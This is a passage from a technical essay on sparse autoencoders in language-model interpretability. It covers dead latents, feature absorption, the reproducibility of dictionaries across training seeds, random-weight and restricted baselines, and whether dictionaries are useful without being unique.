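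Tang and colleagues give a small example in which a model has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The autoencoder has two latents, and only one can fire at a time. Latent 1 has the encoder direction (1, 1), so it fires for both features, and the decoder direction (½, ½), so it reconstructs each of them as (½, ½). Latent 2 has zero weights and is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature, for a total loss of 1.

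If latent 2 took over one of the features, the loss could fall to zero. Gradient descent can't reach that solution, because latent 2 receives no gradient and the gradients that the two features' errors produce on latent 1 cancel. Here the dead latent indicates that the autoencoder is missing a feature.

Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common. For any achievable way of dividing the features among the latents that gives some latent two or more, there is a point with positive loss where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, as long as the same latents keep firing for the same features. If there are at least as many latents as features, counting shows that at least one latent must be dead at such a point. They also trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that resampling dead latents lowered the final loss. This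 fits their account, but also fits other explanations of why resampling helps.

Such cases also occur in experiments. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had millions of dead latents but lacked latents for many London boroughs. In the synthetic test by Simon and colleagues, centring raised the average match to the true features from 0.38 to 0.97.

A feature can also be missing because of the loss function rather than because training got stuck. With an L1 penalty, representing a feature that is always weaker than λ/2 increases the loss, so even the best solution leaves it out while latents are idle. This loss differs from the theorem's requirement of close reconstruction. Whichever the cause, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the live latents. Padding and failure can produce the same number of dead latents, so researchers have to check the reconstruction error and test for missing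 features to distinguish them.

### "Few dead latents means the basis was found"

Removing dead latents doesn't ensure that a sparse autoencoder finds the true basis. A live latent only has to help with reconstruction, and a direction can do that without being a feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, matching pursuit autoencoders had good reconstructions and no dead latents but recovered the true features poorly.

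*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar gap between how well autoencoders reconstruct data and how many of its true features they recover. Each artificial data point combined about 20 of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, and each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

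When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So the number of features recovered depends heavily on the design, and explained variance hardly reflects that difference.

Some errors don't increase the reconstruction loss. The best-known is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property doesn't fire in some cases because a more specific latent represents the property there instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, mentions an example from David Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a latent for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

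Sparsity encourages live latents that don't match the model's features. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1), each at strength 1, so the word "lion" has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs "lion" using values of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A second dictionary keeps the "starts with L" latent but replaces the "lion" latent with one along (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs "lion" on its own with a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct all L-words perfectly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty. Both of its latents are live, although one points halfway between two features.

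The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out because text violates condition 2. The samples would have to include "lion" without "starts with L", but "lion" always starts with L. Tang and colleagues show that whenever concepts under a common parent can share a latent, one of them can also split off into its own latent. By their account, absorption comes from hierarchies in the concepts themselves, so careful training won't necessarily prevent it.

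Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are the smallest units of a model's representations. They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of a first one. According to Paulo and Belrose, the second autoencoder could break latents down into more specific ones. For instance, a latent for Latin verse might be a sum of "Latin" and "verse".

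This is evidence against treating the latents of any one dictionary as the model's basic features. It is weaker evidence that no such features exist, because the parts a meta-autoencoder finds might be closer to them. But the meta-autoencoder is itself a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary size that researchers choose, so the same doubts apply to the parts it finds.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

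If the data determine the dictionary, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens in the same order for every seed. They paired the latents of two runs one to one, choosing the pairing that maximised total similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

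By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

The requirement that both directions match excludes some artifacts, such as Nanda's cluster of rare latents, whose average encoder direction repeated across seeds while the decoder directions varied. But Paulo and Belrose divide by all latents and report no number of dead ones. Dead latents lower such a score because their random directions rarely match. Take two dictionaries of 1,000 latents each:

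| Latents in each run | Number | Similarity to their match |
|---|---|---|
| Live, found by both runs | 600 | 0.95 |
| Live, with no good match | 150 | 0.3 |
| Dead | 250 | 0.1 |

The runs share 60% of all latents, with an average similarity of 0.64, but 80% of live latents, with an average of 0.82. The live latents are the same in both calculations, so including dead latents can make a dictionary look much less reproducible than its usable part.

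Dead latents can also raise the matching score between two autoencoders. If both start from the same weights, latents that never fire in either may keep identical directions and match perfectly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose consider this a likely reason another group found good matches between layers.

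Even if half of the Llama latents were dead, that would not explain all of the disagreement, because 40% of the live ones would still have no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose also found interpretable latents without a match. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 in a test of whether another model could use it to predict where the latent fires. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and apparently responded to something else.

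Larger dictionaries had less overlap between seeds, which dead latents might partly explain, since large dictionaries tend to have more of them. But overlap also fell when more latents could fire on each input. Dead latents are unlikely to be the cause there, because allowing more latents to fire usually leaves fewer of them dead.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, using 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These shares include every latent, and the autoencoders used AuxK to limit dead ones. Silent latents were left out only from the plots of which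 tokens activate a latent. The latents that rarely reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or 18,000 times in 10 million tokens, so as a group they were not dead.

Agreement between seeds also depends on the training method. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in ReLU autoencoders with about 62 active latents, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But these autoencoders explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier studies of GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found over 90% of latents shared between seeds, and point out that those autoencoders were smaller and used ReLU. High agreement between seeds is therefore possible, but the more reproducible dictionary doesn't always explain the most variance.

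Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard measure of quality, and that good training choices can achieve high consistency. Their score is the average similarity between latents from two runs under the best one-to-one pairing, ignoring signs. It covers the whole dictionary, so any dead latents left in it would lower the score. TopK autoencoders on language-model activations reached 0.80. If well-matched latents scored 0.95 and the others 0.2, 80% would be well matched. Matched latents also tended to have similar explanations.

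Song and colleagues also tested a case small enough to satisfy the uniqueness theorem. Their data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with at most 3 present at a time. They used 50,000 random samples, or about 89 for each of the 560 possible sets of three features, while the theorem requires only 4 per set. TopK autoencoders with 16 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU autoencoders.

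In 8 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16 others is typically about 0.68. One-to-one pairing lowers this somewhat, so 0.63 may be close to chance. The comparison may also be unfair to the standard design, because about half of the feature strengths were negative and a ReLU latent can't output negative values. Still, it shows that some autoencoders can miss an answer even when it is unique.

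### What disagreement between seeds does and doesn't refute

A defender of the strong claim can reply that two runs may have learned different parts of the same set of features. If a model has a million features and each dictionary has room for only 100,000, both could be entirely correct and still differ. The data above can't rule this out. But on this view, no single run has found the basis, even if it has no dead latents.

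Gerasimov and colleagues propose another explanation. They found that the unstable latents occupy fewer directions than the stable ones, and that these directions are similar across runs. The unstable latents may therefore cover the same region of activation space in each run but divide it differently.

They tested whether this could happen by generating data in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true features, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different mixtures of these 20 features can give the same activation, which violates the theorem's first condition.

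This experiment had true features by construction, and the runs still disagreed about some of them. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence that an autoencoder hasn't identified the features, but not that there are none. Gerasimov and colleagues say their experiment doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

### Scores from random models and random directions

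Researchers who consider agreement between seeds too strict a test could instead ask whether the latents have clear explanations, but Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that this test is too easy to pass. Latents from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can still get plausible automatic explanations, even though those transformers have learned nothing about language.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2. A large share of the trained model's latents reappeared across seeds. That share was far smaller for the random model, even though its latents could again score well on automatic explanations. This is good evidence that the stable latents depend on something GPT-2 learned, but it doesn't establish that they are its basic features. A training method can produce the same error with every seed, and absorption may be one such error.

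*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses real activations but prevents part of the autoencoder from learning. Its baselines keep the decoder directions fixed at random values, keep the encoder directions fixed, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
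|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline with limited movement is less random than it sounds. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value can still turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. In high dimensions that is far above chance, so such a latent can learn a lot. Even so, high scores on these tests don't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's features, however many of its latents are dead.

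### The reply from usefulness

Much of this evidence doesn't contradict the weak form of the claim, because a dictionary can be useful without being unique or complete. Paulo and Belrose conclude this from their own results and recommend viewing an autoencoder's latents as a practical way to divide up activation space. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also assesses feature recovery and usefulness separately.

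Stable latents, which reappear across training runs, also appear to contribute the most to a dictionary's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because those fire less often. Switching off the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstructions and the model's next-token predictions. The researchers also built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often across runs, and after brief further training these explained nearly as much variance as the originals.

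Under the weak claim, dead latents are mainly wasted capacity, and whether that matters depends on the task. A researcher who has found a reliable latent for legal citations can still use it if half the latents in the dictionary are dead. But someone checking whether a model has a certain kind of harmful feature needs to know which features the dictionary is missing.

The restricted baselines are a harder problem for the weak claim than dead latents are. If directions close to random ones do a task almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, then success at that task is weak evidence of how the model represents anything. Ordinary dictionaries may still be useful, since both kinds scored well, but researchers who defend a dictionary as useful should compare it with such a baseline on the task they care about.
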